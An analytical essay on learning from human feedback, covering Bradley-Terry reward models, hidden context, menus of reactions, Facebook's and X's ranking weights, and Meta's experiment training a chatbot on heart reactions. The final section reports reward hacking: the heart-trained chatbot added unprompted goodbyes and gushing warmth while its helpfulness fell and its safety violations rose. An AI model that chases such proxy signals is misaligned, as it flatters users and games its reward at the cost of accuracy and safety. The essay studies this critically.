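A contractor who ranks two answers doesn't need a cut-off, because she only has to decide which is better. But her choice doesn't show how much better it is. The Bradley–Terry model fills this gap by inferring the strength of a preference from how often people disagree about it. If a share p of people prefer A to B, the gap between the two scores is:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

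Suppose 95% of contractors prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, though none of them cares much. The gap in reward between the two answers is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Suppose also that 60% prefer an answer that warns about a dangerous combination of drugs, and would be appalled to see the warning left out, while 40% find it slightly tiresome. That gap is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, so the spelling mistake counts for about seven times as much as the warning. If the two gaps are additive, the reward model will score a correctly spelled answer without the warning above a misspelled answer with it.

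Inferring the strength of a preference from how often people disagree makes sense in some cases. People comparing two weights by hand make more mistakes when the weights are nearly equal, so frequent disagreement indicates a small difference. The method assumes that everyone is trying to judge the same quantity and that their errors are alike. It fails when people disagree because they want different things.

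*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this failure in general terms. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing, what instructions they had or what day it was. In its example, a chatbot helps American students apply to college. Most of the users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves it for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

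Suppose 80% of the students are well off and each loses 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 10. Mentioning the grant then gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per student. But 80% prefer the answer without it, so the Bradley–Terry model scores that answer 1.39 points higher.

With more than two answers, the result can differ from majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people compare every pair of answers equally often and there is enough data, the reward model will rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer beats each of the others.

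| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B comes first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If the developers had left out C, A would have won, even though C itself cannot win because nobody prefers it to B. B may well be a sensible choice, since nobody ranks it last. The problem is that the result depends on which other answers the developers happened to include.

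The rule also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A best pretended to rank B last, B's average would drop to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. Paid contractors probably have little interest in doing this, but organised groups of users might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always show which answer has the higher average value, however they are analysed. For example, 60% of people might prefer A to B in each of two populations. In the first, those 60% prefer A by 1 unit and the others prefer B by 10, so B is better on average by 3.4 units. In the second, the 60% prefer A by 10 units and the others prefer B by 1, so A is better on average by 5.6. Both populations produce the same data, so any method that picks a winner from the data alone will be wrong about one of them.

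Maximising average value may not always be the right goal for developers. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. A few fanatics who value something at a million units would outweigh everyone else. Counting each choice equally protects against them, but it gives the low-income students no more protection than anyone else.

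Hidden context can also arise when developers combine data that people labelled for different purposes. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which contractors had chosen the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices gave the higher score to the harmful answer in 3.7% of cases, but was useless for judging helpfulness. The figure was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness choices and 25.1% for one trained on both.

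The researchers then trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range is wide where people's choices conflict. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the rate for the combined data fell from 25.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness dropped only from 68.2% to 66.2%. So it is possible to detect a conflict from comparisons, but not how much each side cares.

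### People who press nothing

Contractors at least choose in every comparison they are paid for. Most users press nothing, so the rate that a company records is a product of two things:

recorded rate = share who approve × share of those who press

Suppose 80% of users approve of each of two answers, but only 0.125% of those who approve of the first press the heart, compared with 0.25% for the second. The recorded rates are then 0.1% and 0.2% of all users. The second answer looks twice as good, though it may have received more hearts because it ended a friendlier chat.

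An unpopular answer can benefit in the same way. If only 40% of users approved of the second answer, its recorded rate would be 0.1%, the same as the first answer's. A recorded rate of 0.1% is compatible with almost any level of approval, from 0.1% if everyone who approved pressed the button to 100% if only one in a thousand did.

A large sample makes this error look like a solid finding. If a million people see each answer, the first gets about 1,000 hearts and the second about 2,000. Chance would typically change the first number by only about 30, so it is very unlikely to explain the difference. People do press the heart more often for the second answer, but the company wanted to know how often they approve.

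Adding a thumbs-down button doesn't solve the problem if unhappy users are more likely than happy ones to press a button. Suppose 80% of users approve of an answer and 0.1% of them press thumbs up, while 1% of the remaining 20% press thumbs down. Then 0.08% of all users press thumbs up and 0.2% press thumbs down, so only 29% of the presses are positive even though 80% of users approve. If the press rates were the same for every answer, ranking answers by their share of positive presses would still put them in the right order. A company could also correct for the press rates if it knew them, but users who press nothing don't reveal whether they approved.

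### What else they could have pressed

What a press means also depends on the alternatives. In *Wisniewski and colleagues'* study of Facebook, some people who wanted a dislike button had only Angry to fall back on. Researchers who build robots face a more general version of this problem, because they want robots to learn from all kinds of human behaviour, including corrections, spoken instructions and someone hitting the off switch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating them all as choices from a menu. The researcher needs to specify the options that the person had and the robot behaviour that each option stands for. The person then tends to pick the option whose behaviour she values most:

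P(option c) = exp(β × value of c) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

β measures how reliably she picks the best option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she almost always picks the best one.

Their treatment of reward and punishment applies to thumbs. They treat a reward as a choice of what the robot did over what the person expected it to do, and a punishment as the opposite choice. By analogy, a user who presses thumbs down on a chatbot's answer is choosing the answer she expected instead. With β at 1, the probability of each choice again follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but the company doesn't see the expected answer. If an answer is worth 2 to a user who expected one worth 1, she presses thumbs up with a probability of 73%. If she expected one worth 3, the probability is 27%. So ratings may fall even if answers get no worse, because people have come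 to expect more. The tax user expected a "yes", so a correct "no" was bound to compare badly.

Under the formula, ratings from different menus are also hard to compare. Suppose a user finds an answer useful but too long. The answer is worth 1 to her, and the answer she had expected is worth 0, so when the only buttons are thumbs up and thumbs down, she presses thumbs up 73% of the time. Now the company adds a "too long" button, which stands for a shorter version worth 3. She presses the new button 84% of the time, thumbs up 11% and thumbs down 4%, although neither the answer nor her opinion of it has changed.

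A learning system therefore needs to know the menu of options a person was choosing from to interpret a press correctly. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the menu is implicit, researchers may get it wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when they do. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

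Facebook's hidden buttons could cause the same mistake. A user who always leaves a reaction when a friend has bad news, but doesn't know that holding down the Like button reveals more reactions, will press Like whether or not she is sad. Suppose a learning system starts with a 50% probability that she is sad, and assumes that the better-fitting reaction is worth 3 to her and the other is worth 1. If it also assumes that she chose between Like and Sad, it will calculate that a sad person would have pressed Like only 12% of the time and anyone else 88% of the time. It will then raise the probability that she isn't sad to 88%, when it should have stayed at 50%.

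Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in which a robot learned how much a person dislikes lava by watching her choose a route across a grid. They varied which routes were available to her and which routes the robot assumed were available. In most cases the robot behaved no worse than if it had known her real options. They also proved that the errors from confusing two sets of options cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from both sets and the robot is equally likely to mistake each set for the other.

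But some mistakes were very harmful. The worst occurred when the best route was on the robot's list but not the person's, and each list also contained routes the other lacked. The robot could then take the person's choice for the worst one available and learn the opposite of what she wanted. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that finished at the goal, as people naturally might. The best route avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal, so she chose a long one that crossed some lava. The robot assumed she had considered and rejected the better route, so it learned badly wrong preferences.

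These are toy worlds with simulated people, so the results don't show how often real recommenders or chatbots make such errors. They do suggest that we shouldn't count on the errors cancelling out. A company knows every button it offers, so it will tend to overestimate, and seldom underestimate, how many of them users considered.

### What more data can repair

Collecting more data reduces the errors caused by random noise. Suppose 80% of the people who press thumbs up or thumbs down approve of one answer and 60% approve of another, but one press in twenty hits the wrong button by mistake. The company will record 77% and 59% approval on average. With 25 presses for each answer, the worse one will come out ahead about one time in twelve. With 400 presses each, this will practically never happen. The mistakes make the difference between the answers look slightly smaller, but they don't change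 which is better.

Collecting more hearts does not reduce bias. If the first million come mostly from people who have just had a friendly chat, the next million will too. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, and a larger sample reduces only the variance. To remove the bias, the company has to measure it. It could divide recorded hearts by the press rate, for example, but it would have to learn the press rate from something other than the hearts.

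The hardest cases are those in which two different states of the world would produce exactly the same labels, as with the two populations that both split 60 to 40. Statisticians say that the quantity of interest is not identifiable. Even a perfect record of every press would not be enough to determine it, so the company would need a further assumption or another kind of measurement. Some existing methods use finer ratings or response times.

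Bond and Lang also consider tying the scale to an outcome with natural units. For example, a researcher could define the distance between "pretty happy" and "not too happy" by the difference in suicide rates. They object that the results may depend on which outcome the researcher chooses, and that studying the outcome directly might be better. The same applies to likes. A company could decide how much a like is worth by checking how much longer people stay on the site after giving one, or by asking them a month later whether they were glad to have seen the post. The two methods could easily rank the same posts differently.

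## How platforms turn reactions into a ranking

A platform that ranks posts by people's responses has to decide how much a like counts compared with a comment, a share or an angry face. Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) both use a points system for this. Outsiders know an unusual amount about the two systems because a former Facebook employee disclosed internal documents and X published its code.

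### The weighted sum

Suppose a user opens her feed and the platform has to put two posts in order. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

The post with the higher score goes first. If we think of the weights as points, a post's score is the number of points the platform expects this user's response to earn.

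Facebook (2021) explained its ranking with the example of a user called Juan, who is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article but may be more likely to share the article. The weights given to likes and shares determine which he sees first. Facebook said it based the weights on surveys in which people said which actions were meaningful and worth their time. It had to score more than 1,000 posts per user per day for more than two billion people.

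Here is an invented example with two posts, using weights like Facebook's in 2018. One post is a friend's picture of her new puppy, and the other is an article about a mayor who raised his own salary.

| | Like | Love | Angry | Comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 5 | 5 | 30 | |
| Puppy | 30% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0.70 |
| Mayor | 5% | 0% | 8% | 1% | 0.75 |

The user is six times as likely to like the puppy as the article, but the 0.08 probability that she reacts to the article about the mayor with Angry adds 0.08 × 5 = 0.40 points to its score, so the article ranks first. If the company cuts the weight of Angry from 5 to 4, the article's score drops to 0.67 and the puppy ranks first, even though the predictions and the user's tastes haven't changed.

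Engineers can check the model's predictions against what users do. If it gives many posts an 8% chance of an angry reaction, about 8% of those posts should get one. This check doesn't work for the weights, because users' later behavior can't show whether an angry reaction should be worth 4 points or 5. A platform with the wrong weights could therefore show people the wrong posts even if it predicted every reaction perfectly.

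### Facebook's points

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg said that passively consuming videos and articles was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends and family, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result of the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another reason in the company's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible. One employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

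Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists the points Facebook assigned to interactions in the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. (Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different figures for invitations.) A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so an insult like "You are a disgrace to this town" would have qualified. Facebook could multiply the points by 0.5 if the people involved only belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers, so the same insult from a stranger would have earned 9 points.

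Facebook chose these numbers in a little over a month. It asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and learned that they cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. It also looked at experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. Metz calls the process a mixture of statistics, trial and error, and human judgement. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society objected that Facebook didn't seem to have asked people about the content of the posts and comments. Facebook replied that it had done a significant amount of research and tested three versions on some of its users before launch.

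The experiments suggest that a comment scored highly partly because it encouraged the person who received it to post again. Facebook had good reason to want that, since people were posting less about their own lives. But the same points also helped decide what readers saw, and a post that provokes many comments may be unpleasant to read.

The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. It slowed the decline in comments and generally increased the number of daily users. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

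### The angry face

The Washington Post reported in October 2021, in *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*, that by late 2017 Facebook had decided to count Love, Haha, Wow, Sad and Angry equally, each at five times the weight of a like. According to Nieman Lab's summary of the Post's findings (2021), the company reasoned that if people took the extra step of choosing an emoji, the post had affected them more strongly. That is plausible, but a post can also strongly affect people who hate it.

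Before launch, at least one employee asked whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with controversial posts, according to an exchange quoted in an article carried by Canal Meio. A story about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, while one headed "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would get angry faces and so be shown far more widely. Colleagues answered that this was possible, but that Facebook knew about the risk and was working hard not to promote posts designed to provoke a response. Another employee warned of more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*.

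The evidence took about two years to emerge. In April 2019 an employee wrote that politicians were using angry reactions as a weapon, though he and his colleagues admitted that they had little evidence yet. That November a study found that Angry, Haha and Wow appeared more often on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts than on other political and health content. In December a researcher pointed out that Zuckerberg had once told a user who wanted a dislike button to use the angry face. Facebook was then counting an angry face as four likes, so users who followed his advice were helping to promote the posts they disliked.

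Facebook cut the weights in stages. The table shows the points for one reaction, with a like always worth 1.

| | Angry | Haha, Wow | Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, early 2018 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| December 2019 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Approved September 2020 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Until the last of these changes, Facebook lowered the weights of all the reactions together. Some employees wanted to treat them differently, but a researcher explained in January 2020 that "the voice of caution won out" because others were reluctant to judge the value of different emotions. By July the case against Haha was strong too. The more Hahas a political post received, the less likely its viewers were to think it trustworthy, important or good for their community, yet Haha was the most common reaction to political posts.

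The last step wasn't purely scientific either. Metz quotes a document from that month in which staff chose between 0 and 0.5 for Angry after asking the communications department which number would be "more externally defendable". Accounts differ on the final weight of Sad. Canal Meio's article puts it at 1, the same as Haha and Wow, while Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* reports that it stayed above the weight of a like.

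### What changed when anger counted for nothing

After Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, but were just as active on the site. Nieman Lab, citing the Post's reporting, concludes that there had been no trade-off after all.

This suggests that a less angry feed need not drive users away, but Nieman Lab gives no figures for the size of the improvements. It's also unclear whether the change to Angry alone was responsible. The changes planned for October 2020 also lowered the weights of other reactions and stopped counting deleted ​​and single-character comments. If the data scientists measured all the changes together, some of the improvement may have come from these other changes. They may instead have tested Angry separately, since the internal documents that Gizmodo published include a test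 of reducing its influence.

Activity held up, which isn't very surprising. Wolfe (2021) notes that people pressed Love about 11 billion times a week and Angry only 429 million times. At five points each, Angry would have produced less than 4% as many points as Love. Removing so few points could hardly have driven users away, but it could still make a large difference to the few posts that attracted most of the Angry reactions.

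Other fixes did threaten engagement, and they met more resistance. Facebook also raised a post's score if it expected people further down a chain of reshares to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health information reduced the spread of false posts, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg said that he was open to testing it but wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced MSI. Facebook was using MSI, which was supposed to be a proxy for something good for users, to decide whether to keep a feature that its own staff thought was harmful.

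Penalties for bad posts could also be too small to change the ranking. Facebook sometimes halved the score of a post that its systems had judged harmful. Halving moves a post down only if a competing post has more than half its original score, and a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top.

Facebook's spokespeople told reporters that the company was still trying to understand which content gives people bad experiences, including content that gets a disproportionate number of angry reactions, and to show less of it. They also said that the goal of MSI hadn't changed, that Facebook kept updating the formula based on research and feedback, and that political divisions had been growing for decades before social media. These statements may all be true, but they don't contradict what was reported about the weights.

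A former member of Facebook's integrity staff complained to Platformer that reporters gave internal posts too much authority. Anyone at the company could post about anything, often without knowing much about it, and readers couldn't tell who had a say in decisions because the names were redacted. This is a good reason not to treat the remark about Steve Bannon as the considered view of Facebook's experts. The complaint matters less for the announcement of the new weights, which describes what the company had decided to do.

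### X's published formula

X's ranking uses the same sum. In March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, it published much of the code for its main feed, along with the weights. A like counted 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. The helloai newsletter *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* gives the weight of a report to the moderators as about −369. At that weight, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a user would report a post lowered its score by 0.369 points, enough to cancel a 74% chance that the user would like it.

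The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* supported the large penalty for negative feedback because it lets users improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. It also noted that Twitter changed the file of weights soon after publishing it, so a list of the weights can quickly go out of date. Twitter withheld its training data, trained models and advertising code. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, Messing thought the published code was authentic but highly redacted, and doubted that people could learn much from it.

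Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in January 2026 to publish all the code that decides which posts and advertisements users see. The first release followed on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X's documentation for a May update (2026) describes a model called Phoenix that uses a user's history to predict 15 actions, including liking, replying, sharing, lingering over a post, blocking the author and reporting the post. X adds up the weighted predictions to score each post, with positive weights for actions such as liking and negative weights for actions such as blocking. It then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. X also released a small trained version of Phoenix for people to experiment with, but the documentation doesn't give the values of the weights, so readers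 couldn't use it to work out which of two posts would rank higher.

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that copying a link to a post on X now counts 40 times as much as liking it, based on numbers X supplied on 13 August 2026. X multiplies each weight by the probability that a user will take that action, so the two actions contribute equally if users are 40 times less likely to copy a link than to press like.

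The August release is 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one and also includes code for filtering posts. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X still withholds the systems that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, because spammers could use them to avoid detection. That reason is sensible, but it leaves the release incomplete, since these predictions can matter more to a post than any number of likes. As a partial remedy, X is testing a page where randomly selected users can see which labels may be limiting their posts' reach.

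Outsiders also can't easily confirm that X runs the code it published. In July, Musk promised to publish everything and let outsiders check that it matched the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix before the August release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Their test showed that the published code works, but not that X's servers run the same code with the same weights.

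### How reactions train the people who post

Users can see which of their posts do well and may write more like them. The ranking model then learns from responses to the new posts, so changing the weights can alter what people write as well as the order in which others read it.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that it was rewarding divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that nearly all white people were supposedly guilty of saying. People shared it 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of which attacked BuzzFeed or argued about race. He said his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". That November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

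Political parties told Facebook much the same thing. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly but used what worked.

These reports deserve to be taken seriously because the people who made them were watching their own numbers and had to decide what to post next. But the reports are observational, since nobody randomly assigned parties to the old or new ranking and compared how angry they became. Politics may have been getting nastier anyway, and parties that had started insulting their rivals had an obvious reason to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed also had a commercial interest in getting the ranking changed.

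The best evidence on individuals comes from *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady and colleagues, 2021), a study of 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users whose expressions of outrage had attracted more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage later. This part of the study is also observational, so even with a sample this large, the likes and shares may not have caused the later outrage. For example, a user's angry tweet about a scandal may get many likes because everyone is angry, and she may tweet angrily again the next day because the scandal has got worse, not because of the likes.

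The researchers therefore also ran two experiments, with a total of 240 people, in which they controlled the feedback. Participants became more likely to express outrage when it earned them approval. This is much better evidence of cause and effect, though the participants weren't risking real friendships or reputations. Each kind of evidence makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, and together they make a good case that people learn to express outrage from the likes they get.

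People also adapted to what was normal in their networks. Likes and shares had less effect on users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, perhaps because these users already knew what their followers wanted.

Facebook's experiments with extra likes and comments suggest that feedback may also affect how much people post. But those results concern the number of posts, not their tone, so they don't show whether angry reactions make people angrier.

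Twitter had no angry button. In Brady and colleagues' study, outrage was rewarded with likes and shares, presumably from people who agreed. So Facebook could set the weight of Angry to zero and still reward an outraged post whenever its readers pressed Like or Love.

### What each emotion is worth

The new reactions gave Facebook more information than likes alone, but it weighted all five equally in the ranking score. The model could predict which emotion a post would provoke, but a 5% chance of Love and a 5% chance of Angry each added 0.25 points, so the score did not distinguish between the two reactions.

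The employees who were reluctant to rank emotions had a point, since some anger is justified. But giving every reaction equal weight also ranks emotions, because it treats making someone furious as worth as much as making her laugh. A company can't avoid choosing weights by collecting more data on which reactions people press. It could ask users what they think of the posts, as Facebook did with political posts and Haha reactions, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give their answers relative to clicks and comments.

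A single weight per reaction also can't separate some meanings. A Facebook employee reported that people in Myanmar took a Haha on a post that wasn't a joke as an insult. A positive weight promoted both funny posts and posts whose authors were being mocked. Facebook could set a different weight for Myanmar, but that wouldn't help when people in the same country used a button in two ways.

On any platform, people may press Angry because they hate a post or because they are angry on the author's behalf, so no single weight suits both. A positive weight spreads a post further when people hate it, but a negative weight, like the one X gives to blocking an author, would make a woman's post about her eviction sink because her friends were angry for her. Facebook avoids both mistakes by giving Angry a weight of zero, so a friend who presses it in sympathy does nothing to help others see her post,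 while a friend who presses Love helps it twice as much as one who presses Like.

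## Training AI assistants on users' reactions

Companies use people's reactions to train AI assistants as well as to rank posts. Meta described one such experiment in detail in 2025. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its models several times a day on what programmers do with the output.

### The case for learning from users

Han and colleagues want to learn from users because users know their own needs better than annotators do. The argument is even stronger in programming. Developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments, and they can simulate a computer very faithfully. But users are much harder to simulate, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They train Composer, Cursor's coding model, on real use partly to avoid having to simulate users.

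Users also supply far more data than contractors. Cursor's autocomplete handles over 400 million requests a day, which no team of contractors could come close to labelling. Rankings are slow and expensive to collect, and *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) suggests that contractors would struggle to rank answers by how engaging they are. Feedback from users also stays current, because people start reacting to a new model's answers as soon as a company releases it.

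But the tax user asked her question because she didn't know the rule, so although she can tell whether the answer suited her, she is a poor judge of whether it was true. A programmer can at least run the code. We should therefore expect training on users' reactions to work better when people can check the result themselves than when they rely on the assistant for information.

### How Meta trained a chatbot on hearts

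Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction, though they admit that the choice often begins with "vibes". To check the correlation, they compared people's reactions on their first day with the Meta AI chatbot to whether they were still using it 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as how many prompts they had sent. They chose hearts after finding that a user's odds of staying were 8% higher if the share of messages they gave a heart was ten percentage points higher. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down.

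These effects are small. If 40% of users would otherwise stay, an 8% increase in the odds raises that to 41.9%. The effects are also only correlations. People who like the chatbot from the start are probably more likely both to press hearts and to come back, which would produce the same figures even if getting more people to press hearts had no effect on retention.

Meta then built a reward model to predict hearts. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and a label of 1 or 0 for whether the reply received a heart. Only 0.1% of replies usually receive a heart, so nine in ten batches of 100 examples would contain none. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% in a dataset of one million examples. Meta would need about 100 million messages to collect those 100,000 hearts. Raising the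 share makes the predicted probabilities too high, but it needn't change which of two replies scores higher.

On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen reply with a heart above a randomly chosen reply without one 85% of the time. But the reward model also takes the conversation as input, so it could achieve much of that AUROC by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people press hearts, even if it couldn't tell a better reply from a worse one.

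Comparing different versions of the chatbot on the same prompts avoids this problem. Han and colleagues had ten versions answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's scores for each. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart rate when Meta tried each version on real users. Even with only ten versions, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80. The researchers suggest that Meta use the score to block any release that would lower the heart rate, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They caution that not every signal is this predictable, and that retention is much harder to model.

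But nobody had trained those ten versions to earn hearts, so they had no particular tendency to write text that the reward model overrates. Han and colleagues then ran the more important test by training on the reward model's score.

Researchers at Meta started from a version of the company's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They used three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and heart reactions, each with its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers to a prompt, and the training program selected the best and made similar answers more likely, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The researchers trained three chatbots, keeping the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 and varying only the weight for heart reactions. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three chatbots, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

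| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of hearts in training | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart rate rose roughly as the reward model had predicted. The model's average score was 18% higher for the moderate version than for the baseline and 33% higher for the aggressive one. With a million prompts per version, the heart rates correspond to about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. Han and colleagues' confidence interval for the aggressive version's increase runs from 19% to 37%, so that increase is almost certainly real. The interval for the moderate version runs from 0.7% to 19%, but it treats every prompt as independent.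 One user may send dozens of prompts, so the true interval is probably wider and may include zero.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages don't mean much, because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model and their zero is arbitrary. The gaps between scores are easier to interpret. A gap of 0.07 means people would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means they would prefer it to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. Helpfulness therefore fell modestly, and safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. The paper's summary, that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", seems generous.

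The experiment also measured hearts rather than retention, although Han and colleagues chose hearts mainly for their link with retention. They leave training for retention and trust to future work.

### What the hearts taught the chatbot

The most visible change was in tone. When a user said thank you, the baseline reply included a wish for a wonderful rest of the day, while a higher-scoring one included a wish for "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Replies had more exclamation marks but did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people had also pressed hearts before.

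The chatbots also began to say goodbye. The aggressive version sometimes did so after the user typed gibberish or just "ok", then said goodbye again in its next reply. In another example, a high-scoring reply to a greeting said how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

People often press a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one in the training data. The word itself may have had no effect. Suppose replies at the end of a pleasant chat get hearts 0.3% of the time and all other replies 0.08% of the time, whether or not they include a goodbye. If 9% of all replies come at the end of a pleasant chat, the overall rate is about 0.1%. If 55% of replies containing "bye" come there, their rate is about 0.2%. The reward model could learn from this that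 goodbyes earn hearts, even though the pleasant chat caused both the goodbyes and the hearts.

A reward model used only for prediction could safely treat a goodbye as a sign that a heart is more likely. This becomes a problem when another model is trained to raise the reward model's score, because the second model can write "bye" at any time, which is easier than giving someone a pleasant chat.

The goodbyes probably don't account for many of the extra hearts. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 2 more replies per 100 than the baseline. Even if each of these replies got hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the total by only about 2%, but it rose by 28%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, presumably the warmer tone. So users did respond to the change in personality, and the farewells were largely a side effect.

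To reduce the farewells, Han and colleagues tried several weights and chose a lower one. The moderate version still used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, but it didn't repeat itself. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This should help, because a goodbye is useful when the user is leaving but not when they have just said hello.

Refusals were another problem. Users are unlikely to press a heart when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, even if the refusal is correct. Nearly all refusals therefore went into the data as zeros, and the reward model gave low scores even to valid ones. Filtering out such cases with a simple safety classifier made little difference, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. Users may be equally annoyed by refusals of harmful and harmless requests, in which case a reward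 model cannot use their reactions to distinguish the two.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. People who pressed hearts on factual answers could only reward answers that seemed correct to them. If half the tax users had received a correct "no" and the other half a false "yes", the false answer would probably have collected more hearts. Han and colleagues fairly concluded that their reward model was likely to be useful only for improving tone and style, which is a much narrower goal than learning what users really want.

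### Training on single labels without a reward model

Meta's users reacted to one answer at a time, but the standard methods need pairs of answers. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters with a public dataset of helpfulness comparisons. They randomly removed one answer from each pair and labelled the other 1 if the contractor had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank with more data.

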